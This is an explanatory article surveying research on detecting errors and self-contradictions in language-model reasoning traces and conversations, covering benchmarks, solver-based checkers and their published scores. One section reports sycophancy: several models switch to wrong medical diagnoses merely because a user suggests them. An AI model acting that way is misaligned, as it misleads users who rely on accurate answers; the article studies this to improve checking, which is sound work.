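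*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a test built from 1,236 traces written by three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

Labelling every line of such traces would have taken too long, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the lines into sections, each dealing with one part of the problem. Traces averaged 16 sections. People with master's degrees or doctorates then marked which sections contained an error, where the error began and how to correct it. They also marked whether a section helped reach the right answer and whether the model was reconsidering earlier work. Automatic checks had already picked out traces that were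 likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench doesn't show how often reasoning models make mistakes.

The table gives some of the scores published in early 2025 for finding the faulty sections. All but one of the checkers are general language models that read the whole trace and list the faulty sections. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution.

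| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo's reported F1 is 40.8%, although the usual formula gives about 45% from its precision and recall. The reported score is lower because the researchers calculate F1 for each trace and then average the results.

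Even the best checker missed over two-fifths of the faulty sections, and most of the sections it flagged were fine. The reasoning models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, whereas in the fictional-map test the reasoning model o4-mini did far better than GPT-4o. The map test used artificial descriptions, unlike DeltaBench's traces, and o4-mini is newer than any model in the table. These scores are for models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so they are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would perform.

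The general models did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. The performance of process reward models varied less with trace length, because they score one section at a time, but their overall scores were low.

Process reward models may still be useful for deciding where to look. In 49% of traces, the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest contained an error. The five sections it scored lowest included 83% of the faulty sections that any five could include. A person or a stronger model could check those five instead of all 16. The 72-billion-parameter version of the model did slightly worse on both measures.

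Models were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models' traces. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower on its own traces. Developers would do better to have a trace judged by a different model from the one that wrote it.

DeltaBench (He et al.) also found that about two-thirds of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not lead to the right answer. The model may reread a faulty step and approve it, or replace it with another faulty one. A checker therefore can't treat a phrase such as "let me check that again" as evidence that a contradiction has been resolved. It has to confirm that the model withdrew the earlier claim.

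### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A judge that finds the first error in a trace still has to decide what to do with everything built on it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give an example from algebra. The problem states that

x / (3x − 7) = 2/5

but the model copies the fraction as 3/5. It then multiplies out and gets 5x = 9x − 20, where the right side should be 9x − 21. Finally it solves its own equation and gets x = 5.

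The trace contains three different faults. Copying 3/5 contradicts the problem. The multiplication would be wrong even if the fraction were 3/5. The last step is correct algebra, since 5x = 9x − 20 gives x = 5, but the result is wrong because the equation is false. The right answer is 14. The researchers call this last fault a propagated error.

A judge that compares the last step with the one before it will find that they agree, and may approve the last step. If it compares the answer with the original problem, it will find a contradiction, because 5 / (15 − 7) is 5/8. That comparison is easy here but gets harder when fifty steps separate the problem from the answer.

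ARES, the method that You and colleagues propose, goes through the trace in order and tests each step only against claims that have already passed. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a given set of claims supports the next one:

1. Start with the facts stated in the problem.
2. Estimate the probability that the claims kept so far support the next step.
3. Keep the step with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
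4. Repeat to the end of the trace.
5. Run the whole procedure many times and average each step's probability over the runs.

ARES uses the average as the step's score and flags steps that score below a threshold. Suppose the model gives step 1 a probability of 0.9, and step 2 follows only from step 1. ARES keeps step 1 in about nine runs out of ten. Step 2 has full support in those runs and none in the others, so its score is also about 0.9. If step 1 had a probability of 0.1, step 2 would score about 0.1, even though it follows from step 1.

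The researchers tested this on artificial proofs called ClaimTrees. Each proof has a list of rules with meaningless names and a starting fact, and the model under test must judge each step. The researchers delete a rule that the proof needs, so they know exactly where the proof goes wrong. In one published example, the rules include VD → H3, H3 → AZ and SG → C6, but not AZ → SG.

| Step | Correct label | ARES | Checked against all earlier steps | Judge reading the whole proof |
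|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | Sound | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | Sound | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use AZ → SG to derive SG | Unsound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | Unsound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three checkers caught the missing rule. Two of them then approved the last step, because SG → C6 is a real rule and SG appears earlier in the proof. ARES did not approve it, because it had already dropped SG.

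The advantage is large on proofs built to contain propagated errors, and small or absent on more natural traces. The table below gives scores with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The task in CaptainCookRecipes is to judge whether cooking steps are possible given the ingredients and earlier steps, and PRMBench contains solutions with altered steps.

| Test | ARES | Checked against all earlier steps | Judge reading the whole trace |
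|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |

On artificial proofs of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a score of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. On DeltaBench it barely beat the simpler method of testing each step against everything before it. You et al. suggest that natural traces contain fewer propagated errors and that annotators don't always mark them. If annotators mark only the original mistake, a checker that also flags the errors that follow from it will lose points for flags that are arguably right.

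The DeltaBench results are newer than those in the original paper, and in both sets a whole-trace judge built on GPT-4o mini performed poorly. The increase from 40.8% to 0.708 shouldn't be read as progress, because the two groups appear to average their scores differently. The underlying model also affects which method does best. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ARES scored 0.498 on DeltaBench, while testing each step against the problem statement alone scored 0.579.

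ARES has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers less than its name might suggest. For a trace of m steps, N runs are enough to estimate every score to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 265 runs. The guarantee is that more runs would hardly change the scores, but the scores could still be wrong because they all come from the same language model's estimates. Many runs repeat the same question, so the researchers needed fewer queries than the formula implies. Cutting the runs from 265 to 17 made little difference on the artificial tests.

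The design that lets ARES catch propagated errors can also multiply false alarms. Suppose the language model gives a sound early step a score of 0.2. ARES then drops the step in four runs out of five, and every later step that needs it loses its support in those runs. With a threshold of 0.5, ARES would flag the early step and all the later ones that depend on it. Ten flags in a row could therefore come from ten errors, from one error and its consequences, or from one misjudged correct step. Readers should check the earliest flag first, because if it is mistaken, the others may be too.

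### Checking each step with a solver

A solver can replace the judge's estimate with a proof if the trace is first translated into formulas. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this one step at a time. A language model writes a formula Fᵢ for step i, and the solver Z3 compares it with K, the set of formulas established so far.

The solver first checks whether the formulas in K can all be true together with Fᵢ. If they can't, K implies that Fᵢ is false, and VeriCoT records a contradiction. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the formulas in K can all be true together with ¬Fᵢ. If they can't, K implies Fᵢ, and the step passes.

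Many steps in ordinary reasoning pass neither test, since people and models leave out facts that seem obvious. For these steps, VeriCoT has a language model suggest missing premises from the question, the supplied documents or common sense. The solver discards any premise that conflicts with K and checks whether the rest are enough to prove the step. If not, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded. It marks a step as untranslatable if the language model can't write a valid formula for it.

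The paper's example question is whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. According to a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

| Step in the trace | Formula | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ livesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ parent(bob, charlie) | The question says so |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense supplies a premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
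| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | For every x: if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x) | The document has a broader rule, for everyone under 21 |
| 4. Charlie qualifies. | qualifies(charlie) | It follows from steps 1 to 3 |

The translation has to use the same names throughout. If the language model wrote "charles" in one formula and "charlie" in another, the solver would treat them as two people and miss any contradiction between the steps. When the model reaches step 2, it has a word for "birth year" but none for "age", so it adds one to the vocabulary and retries the translation, up to three times.

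If the last step had been "Charlie does not qualify," the solver would have found a contradiction at once, because the first three steps prove that he does.

A second variation in the paper shows that a solver uses only the formulas it is given. Suppose step 2 had been that Charlie is at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report an inconsistency, because the premise about birth years contradicts the claim. But that premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18, and a 14-year-old would satisfy both statements. Under the published formulas, the claim is ungrounded but contradicts nothing. To prove a contradiction, the solver would also need the fact that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Human readers supply this fact without noticing, so the error is easy to miss.

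VeriCoT also can't withdraw a claim, because the published algorithm adds formulas to K and never removes any. If a model wrote "the fast train will get her there", and then "wait, it doesn't run today, so it won't", the solver would report a contradiction that the model had already resolved. A supposition causes a similar problem unless the language model translates it as an "if" statement. The method therefore works better on tidy explanations than on the pages of trial and error that reasoning models often produce.

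### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from 2024, on three sets of questions: ProofWriter, which has small collections of made-up facts and rules; BioASQ, which has biomedical questions with research abstracts; and SARA, which has questions about American tax law. A trace passes only if every step passes.

The last column below follows from the published percentages.

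| Test | Traces that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among traces that passed | Right answers among traces that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The fourth column, which the researchers call precision, gives the share of fully verified traces that end in the right answer. It doesn't measure VeriCoT's precision as a contradiction detector, which is how often it is right when it reports a contradiction.

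On ProofWriter, passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence that a trace's answer is right. On the biomedical questions, passing is weak evidence, since 84.3% of the traces that passed had the right answer, compared with about 80% of those that failed. Some of the failed traces may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which VeriCoT is supposed to catch, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

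Most traces failed on all three tests, usually because of an ungrounded step rather than a contradiction. A failed trace may be missing a premise that everyone would accept, or it may contain something the solver's language can't express. These failures are mostly unhelpful for finding contradictions unless the checker reports the reason for each one.

Nearly all the traces that passed depended on the suggested premises. Without them, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. The quality of the premises therefore matters, because a language model may invent one to prove a step. A judge, itself a language model that makes mistakes, found 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable on the tax questions, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 93.0% on the biomedical questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formulas follow from the premises, not that the premises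 are true or that the formulas match the English.

VeriCoT can also give its findings back to the model that wrote the trace. The model receives the steps, formulas, premises and errors, and writes a new version. The basic form of this feedback had the following effects:

| Test | Traces that passed, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
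| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Adding the judge's opinion of each premise raised the pass rate a little more on ProofWriter and BioASQ, to 60.6% and 36.9%, but lowered it to 23.0% on SARA. With either form of feedback, many more traces passed, but the share of right answers hardly changed. The model seems mainly to have learned to write explanations that the solver could check. Such explanations have some value in law or medicine, where people need to inspect the reasoning, but they don't by themselves correct wrong conclusions.

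Traces that pass can also serve as training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Claude's verified traces and then on pairs of one passing and one failing trace. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on ProofWriter and from 77.4% to 79.4% on BioASQ. Training on randomly chosen Claude traces instead gave 47.3% and 78.5%, so most of the gain on ProofWriter came from selecting the traces, while on BioASQ even randomly chosen ones helped.

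### Which step gets the blame

When two steps contradict each other, VeriCoT always marks the later one as the contradiction. Suppose Charlie was born in 2005, and a trace wrongly gives his age as at most 15 in step 2, then correctly concludes in step 3 that he turns 18 during 2023. VeriCoT would mark step 2 as ungrounded, but the published algorithm still adds ungrounded steps to the established formulas. The solver then finds that step 3 contradicts step 2, so VeriCoT records step 3 as the contradiction and does not add it to those formulas. Later steps that rely on Charlie's real age may also fail.

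AbductionBench's judge would label step 2 of the same trace, and that label happens to be correct here. In the train example, though, the same rule labeled two steps that were right. Each method follows a fixed convention for which of the conflicting claims to mark, regardless of which one is false.

ARES would probably handle this trace better because it drops unsupported steps before testing later ones. If its language model flagged "at most 15" as unsupported, step 3 would pass. If the model labeled the false age as supported, ARES would usually keep it and might reject the true statement that follows, as VeriCoT does.

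VeriCoT and ARES need only the steps written so far, so a developer could run either one during generation to stop a model before it builds on a mistake. But a check made right after a contradiction can't tell whether the model will correct it in the next sentence or leave it in place. Waiting until the end of the trace shows whether the model corrected it, but lets the model continue from a false claim.

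In either case, the checker should show both steps and any premise that the solver used to connect them. If it shows only the flagged step, the person or model correcting the trace may change a true claim to agree with a false one, and the revised trace will then pass the check.

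## Finding contradictions across the turns of a conversation

A chatbot contradicts itself if it says it can't eat spicy food and later says it eats spicy food every day, even if many turns separate the two statements. In 2021, Nie and colleagues released DECODE, a collection of dialogues for training and testing programs that detect such contradictions. Their detectors gave a verdict without an explanation.

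Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, trained small open models to detect and explain contradictions, and then had a model rewrite the dialogue. This model changes one of the two contradictory statements, normally the later one, or both. For training and testing, ChatGPT wrote 6,130 dialogues in which one speaker contradicts themselves. Mistral 7B classified 63.8% of the test dialogues correctly before training and 97.4% afterwards. That gain is hard to interpret because the consistent dialogues came from two older collections, so a model could have scored well by recognising ChatGPT's style. The dialogues were also short, at about four sentences each.

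### Keeping a record of commitments

In a longer conversation, a checker needs a record of which claims still hold. The record has to include the user's statements as well as the model's, because the user sets the task and can change it. The following example shows how the record might develop while someone plans a journey.

| Turn | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| User: I have to be in Leeds by 9 on Sunday. | Adds a requirement |
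| Model: The fast train gets in at 8. | Adds a commitment: on Sunday, the fast train arrives at 8 |
| User: Would Monday be easier? | Notes a proposal, but the requirement is still Sunday |
| Model: On Monday it gets in at 8:30. | Adds a commitment about Monday |
| User: No, let's stick with Sunday. | Drops the proposal |
| Model: Sorry, I was wrong. The fast train doesn't run on Sundays. | Removes the commitment about Sunday and adds its replacement |
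| Model, later: Take the fast train and you'll be there by 8. | Contradicts the replacement |

The checker should flag only the last turn. If it never removed claims, it would also flag the apology. If it didn't record the day, it would wrongly flag 8 and 8:30 as a contradiction. Removing one claim can also affect others. If the model had told the user to book a seat on the Sunday fast train, that advice should be removed too, so the record should include which claims depend on which.

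VISTA, the conversation checker from Lewis and colleagues, keeps a simpler record. After each turn it stores verified claims and subjective ones, such as opinions, but leaves out claims that lack evidence. The published procedure has no step for withdrawing stored claims. Leaving out unsupported claims makes sense for fact-checking, but it means VISTA can miss contradictions. If the model makes an unsupported claim in turn 2 and denies it in turn 9, VISTA has no record of the first claim to compare with the denial.

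Conversations are also harder to split into claims than reports. "No, only the slow one" is unclear without the question before it. VISTA therefore gives the model that extracts claims all the earlier turns, and has it process whole turns instead of single sentences. Lewis and colleagues tested this on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, where the task was to spot turns containing something the checker could not verify. Without the earlier turns, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.2%. Removing the store of past claims made no difference on FaithDial, since the passage supplied with each turn was usually enough to check it.

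### Why claims need their context

The store matters more when the task is to find contradictions. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts one of their own earlier turns and 250 without a contradiction. They ran VISTA normally and again with the full conversation added to its claim-checking prompts. They also asked each model to judge the dialogues directly, without splitting them into claims. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

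| Model | VISTA | VISTA with the full conversation | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the conversation raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 points for GPT-5. Almost all of GPT-5's gain came from recall, which rose from 15.2% to 86.4%.

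An example from the study shows why. One extracted claim is that the assistant's brother lives out of town, and another is that the assistant's brother lives in the city. On their own, these claims are consistent, because the assistant could have two brothers. The dialogue makes clear that both are about the same brother. Rewriting a sentence to stand alone is supposed to preserve such information, but the fact that there is only one brother may not be stated in any sentence. GPT-5 may have scored below GPT-4o in the normal setup because it interpreted the isolated claims more literally. The gap in VISTA's store could also have lowered the scores, since these dialogues came without reference documents and many ordinary claims would have lacked evidence.

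Lewis and colleagues write that VISTA with the full conversation beat direct judgement for four of the five models. That is true of accuracy, but on F1 it did so for only three. Llama's F1 of 67.0 with direct judgement, though, is barely above the 66.7 that flagging every dialogue in this test would score. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, did best with the simplest method, which was to give it the conversation and ask whether it contained a contradiction. Its score fell only from 86.1 to 85.1 when the researchers kept the conversation but removed the store of claims, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 72.7 to 50.0. A store of claims therefore helps weaker judges find contradictions, but with a strong judge its main value is that a person can see which two claims contradict each other.

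### Contradictions that depend on a qualifier

A model rarely contradicts itself as openly as the chatbot that changed its answer about spicy food. It might say that the 8 o'clock train runs only on weekdays, then six turns later recommend that train for "any morning next week", which includes the weekend. Both statements sound reasonable, and they conflict only in the few words about when the train runs.

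*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice this kind of fault. Each test item has two conversations based on the same document, one of which contains a single flaw in one turn. There are seven types of flaw. In one, called self-contradiction, a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim. The others include inventing an answer, dodging the question and forgetting an instruction. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and was instructed to keep the flawed turn the same length and tone as the rest.

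A judge gets credit for an item only if it picks the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. This prevents a judge from scoring by choosing the right conversation for the wrong reason. The researchers rate judges and items on one scale, as if each judge played a match against each item and won by getting all three answers right. A judge rated 400 points above an item is 10 times as likely to beat it as to lose.

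Among 21 judges, ratings ranged from 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On an item rated 1,559, Gemini would have a 91% chance of success and gpt-oss-20b a 1% chance. The weakest judges labelled far too many of the flaws as dodging the question. The researchers rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, a middling judge, in four ways, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6.

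The test has two limitations as a measure of how well judges detect contradictions. The ratings combine all seven types of flaw, so a judge could rank highly and still be poor at noticing shifted qualifiers. The model that writes the conversations also has an advantage in judging them. When Opus 4.7 wrote the items instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

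### Checking every answer with a solver

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses a solver instead of a judge and records commitments as formulas. Its test has 390 case files, each a short set of facts and rules about something like a schedule, an access policy or a diagnosis. Each case file comes with bundles of about five related questions on average. The model must label the statement in each question as entailed (the case file proves it), contradicted (the case file disproves it) or unknown.

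The record, which the researchers call the belief state, starts with the formulas for the case file. Each answer then adds to it. If the statement in the question is χ, the answer "entailed" adds χ, "contradicted" adds ¬χ, and "unknown" adds nothing. After t answers, the belief state is

Bₜ = φ(P) ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ

where φ(P) stands for the case file, each ψ is what one answer added, and ∧ means "and". The solver checks after every answer whether the whole of Bₜ can be true.

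Suppose that, according to the case file, the train arrives at 8 or at 9, and again let p and q stand for the two arrival times.

| Statement in the question | Model's answer | Belief state | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train has a dining car. | Unknown | p ∨ q | Yes |
| The train arrives at 8. | Contradicted | (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p | Yes |
| The train arrives at 9. | Contradicted | (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q | No |

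When the check fails, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of the model's answers that can't all be true alongside the case file. Here the core is ¬p and ¬q. It doesn't include the answer about the dining car, so the model can keep that answer. The core is easy to find when only two answers clash, but a solver's core can also include answers that aren't part of the contradiction. The next section explains how to remove them.

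The program then shows the model the case file, the current question and the core, and asks for a repair. There are three kinds:

1. Change the current answer, for instance from "entailed" to "unknown".
2. Keep the current answer but weaken the formula taken from it, for instance by dropping a detail that the question didn't ask about.
3. Withdraw one or more of the earlier answers in the core.

The program accepts a repaired set only if the solver finds it consistent. It ranks the repairs that pass by how few earlier answers they withdraw, then by whether they leave the current label unchanged, then by how simple their formula is. After two failed attempts, it sets the current answer to "unknown".

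These preferences favor keeping the earlier answers, much as VeriCoT attributes a contradiction between two reasoning steps to the later one. In the train example, the case file doesn't establish either arrival time, so the correct label for both is "unknown". Changing only the last answer to "unknown" makes the bundle consistent but leaves the answer about 8 o'clock wrong.

Changing the current answer to "unknown" always works, because it restores the belief state from before the question, which was consistent. A program that strictly applied the published preferences would therefore never withdraw an earlier answer if the model also offered that repair. But in the paper's example, the model's second answer, that two meetings can overlap, is wrong and conflicts with its fifth, that the room's capacity is respected. The program corrects the second answer, which is sensible but goes against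 those preferences.

### How much comes from checking and how much from repair

The main score is the share of bundles whose final belief state is consistent. Salla and colleagues also report when contradictions appear and how much work it would take to remove them. For example, if the fourth answer in a bundle of five causes a contradiction that the model never fixes, the belief state is consistent after three of the five answers, so the prefix score is 0.6. One answer in five turned a consistent state into an inconsistent one, so the contradiction density is 0.2. If changing one answer would restore consistency, the revision cost is 1.

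With checking and repair combined, the share of consistent bundles rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1. The averages for five models separate the effects of checking and repair, with time given relative to answering without a solver.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Revision cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Check, and answer "unknown" if there is a contradiction | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
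| Check, and ask the model to try again | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.42 |
| Check, and ask for a repair using the core | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 1.51 |

Checking accounts for 0.32 of the total rise of 0.39 in consistency, and asking the model to try again adds 0.04. Showing it the core adds only 0.03, although the repairs that use the core also have the highest accuracy. When the researchers allowed only the current answer to change, the share of consistent bundles was 0.89 instead of 0.91.

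Making each answer more accurate improves consistency much less than repair does. When DeepSeek-R1 answered every question 20 times and took a majority vote, its accuracy was 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.85 it reached with repair. Yet only 63% of its bundles were consistent, and voting took 2.75 times as long as answering once. Each question is voted on separately, so five answers that are each probably right can still contradict each other.

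Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with the method. If the program answers "unknown" whenever the solver finds a contradiction, every bundle should end up consistent, but the average is 0.84. Salla and colleagues say the gains don't come from answering "unknown" more often. In a second set of results, however, checking alone raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent bundles from 0.62 to 0.92. At least one answer in each of those extra bundles must have become "unknown", which comes to at least about 6% of all answers, yet the reported share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy or why the same model starts at 0.56 in one set of results and 0.62 in the other. A large benefit from checking is plausible because it follows from the design, but the exact gains need independent confirmation.

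The test is also easier than a real conversation. Every case file comes with a version in formulas, so the model has to translate only its own answers, and the researchers judged about 93% of those translations correct. The facts stay fixed throughout, whereas chatbot users add facts, correct them and change what they want.

### When the user changes the task

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, studied what happens when a user proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. In one example, a user wants the total price of a purchase that includes four bags, and partway through the conversation suggests buying two bags instead. The total drops from $300 to $150 if the user accepts the change and stays at $300 if the user rejects it.

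The researchers did this with 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools. They wrote four versions of each conversation: one without interruption, one in which the user clarifies a requirement, one in which the user rejects a change, and one in which the user accepts it. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including several from 2026.

| How the model received the task | Correct answers |
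|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns, without interruption | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with a clarification | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a rejected change | 47.4% |

Most of the loss comes from spreading the task over several turns, not from changes of mind. Proposing a change and then rejecting it lowers accuracy by a further 8 points, even though the task stays the same. Accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when the researchers put the whole task, the proposal and the rejection in a single message.

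Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model got right without interruption but wrong after a rejected change. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of these wrong answers. After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of the new errors. The researchers suggest that models treat everything mentioned in the conversation as still in effect. Repetition makes this worse. After four rejected proposals, accuracy was 20.8 points below the uninterrupted version, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification.

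A contradiction checker can make the same mistake. If it treats every number in the conversation as current, it will flag the correct answer of $150 after the user has accepted two bags, because the user originally asked for four. If it discards the old requirement as soon as someone questions it, it will miss the error when a model answers $150 after the user has rejected the change. The checker should wait until the user decides, then compare the answer with whichever requirement the user has settled on. When the user has rejected the change, $150 might not contradict anything the model itself has said, so a checker that records only the model's commitments could miss the error too.

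The same idea can also be used to train models. A fixed copy of the model sees a clean statement of the task as it stands after the user's decision. The model being trained sees the whole conversation and learns to match the copy's predictions. With this training, average accuracy across four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Accuracy remained lowest, at 38.6%, after rejected changes, and ordinary training on examples did about as well in those cases.

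### When the model accepts a suggestion

If a user suggests a different answer and the model withdraws its old one to adopt it, a record of the model's commitments shows a proper correction and no contradiction. The new answer may still be wrong, because models sometimes switch without a good reason.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models and three sets of medical questions. The model first chooses between a wrong diagnosis and "none of the above". If it correctly picks "none of the above", the next message offers another option, which is either the right answer or another wrong one, and asks the model to keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often several models switched on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams.

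| Model | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.1% | 47.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 36.3% | 65.7% |

Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for when a model switches to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Three Qwen3 models (with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a couple of very small models did this. Most of the others switched to right answers much more often than to wrong ones, though many still accepted wrong ones far too often. GPT-5.2 did worse on the other two sets of questions, where it accepted about a fifth of the wrong suggestions.

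The researchers attribute blind switching largely to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, but chance may better explain it in the Qwen3 models. A model that switched only out of sycophancy would do so nearly every time, but these models switched about half the time. In a related test, the model had to choose the right answer over one wrong option and then keep it as the user offered the others. With four possible answers, that takes three choices between two options, and random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. The three Qwen3 models succeeded 12.8% to 13.5% of the time on the two other sets of questions, although they answered more than half of the same questions correctly when they saw all the options at once. The researchers asked for answers without any reasoning, which may have left these models close to guessing.

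A checker can't approve a change of answer just because the model announced it. A useful record would also store the reason for each change, so that a reader could tell whether the model changed its answer because of a new test result or only because the user asked "are you sure it isn't something else?"

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Sometimes the first sign that a model has misread something the user said is that the user rejects its proposal, possibly many turns later. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for locating the original mistake. Loci looks for misread user replies rather than contradictions between the model's own claims, but both problems require working out which entry in a record is wrong.

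The method needs a list of everything the user might want. Suppose the user asks for a train "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." It correctly records that the train must be direct and cost less than £50. The assistant offers a train that meets all three recorded requirements, and the user turns it down. Four other trains are available.

Loci estimates how likely each train is to be the one the user wants. In a simple version of the calculation, each recorded requirement has a 0.9 chance of being right. A train's weight is then the product of 0.9 for each requirement it meets and 0.1 for each one it breaks.

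| Train | Before 6 p.m. | Direct | Under £50 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:30 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 |
| 19:15 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 |
| 16:00 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.081 |
| 17:00 | Yes | No | No | 0.009 |

Dividing each weight by the total, 0.252, gives the probability b(x) that the user wants train x. The score for a requirement is the total probability of the trains that it rules out:

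cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every x that requirement i excludes

"Before 6 p.m." excludes the first two trains, so its score is 0.162/0.252, or 0.64. "Direct" scores 0.36 and "under £50" scores 0.04. The scores can add up to more than 1 because several requirements may be wrong at once.

The assistant then acts on the highest score. If the score is above an upper threshold, the assistant deletes the requirement. If it is between the upper threshold and a lower one, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement. If it is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps the requirement. Deleting without asking spares the user a question but may remove something true, which the user then has to repeat.

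Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on the game of twenty questions, in which the assistant has to identify a hidden item from yes-or-no answers. They first planted errors so that they knew where each one was. At the highest error rate, the entry that Loci ranked first was wrong in 74.4% of the failed games. The figure was 62.8% for the best alternative, which counts how many items become possible again when an entry is removed.

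Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also played freely and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, it needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges to find the right item with Loci, compared with 20.2 when the player was asked to confirm earlier entries one by one, starting with the latest. Llama was also a poor judge of its own mistakes, though a stronger model might do better. Confirming entries in the order Loci gave took 41% fewer exchanges than confirming them in the order Llama ranked them.

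Loci works only when someone can list all the possible answers, as with trains, hotels or items in a game. It also assumes that the user's preferences never change. If the user asked for a morning train and later preferred an evening one, Loci would treat the original request as a misreading.

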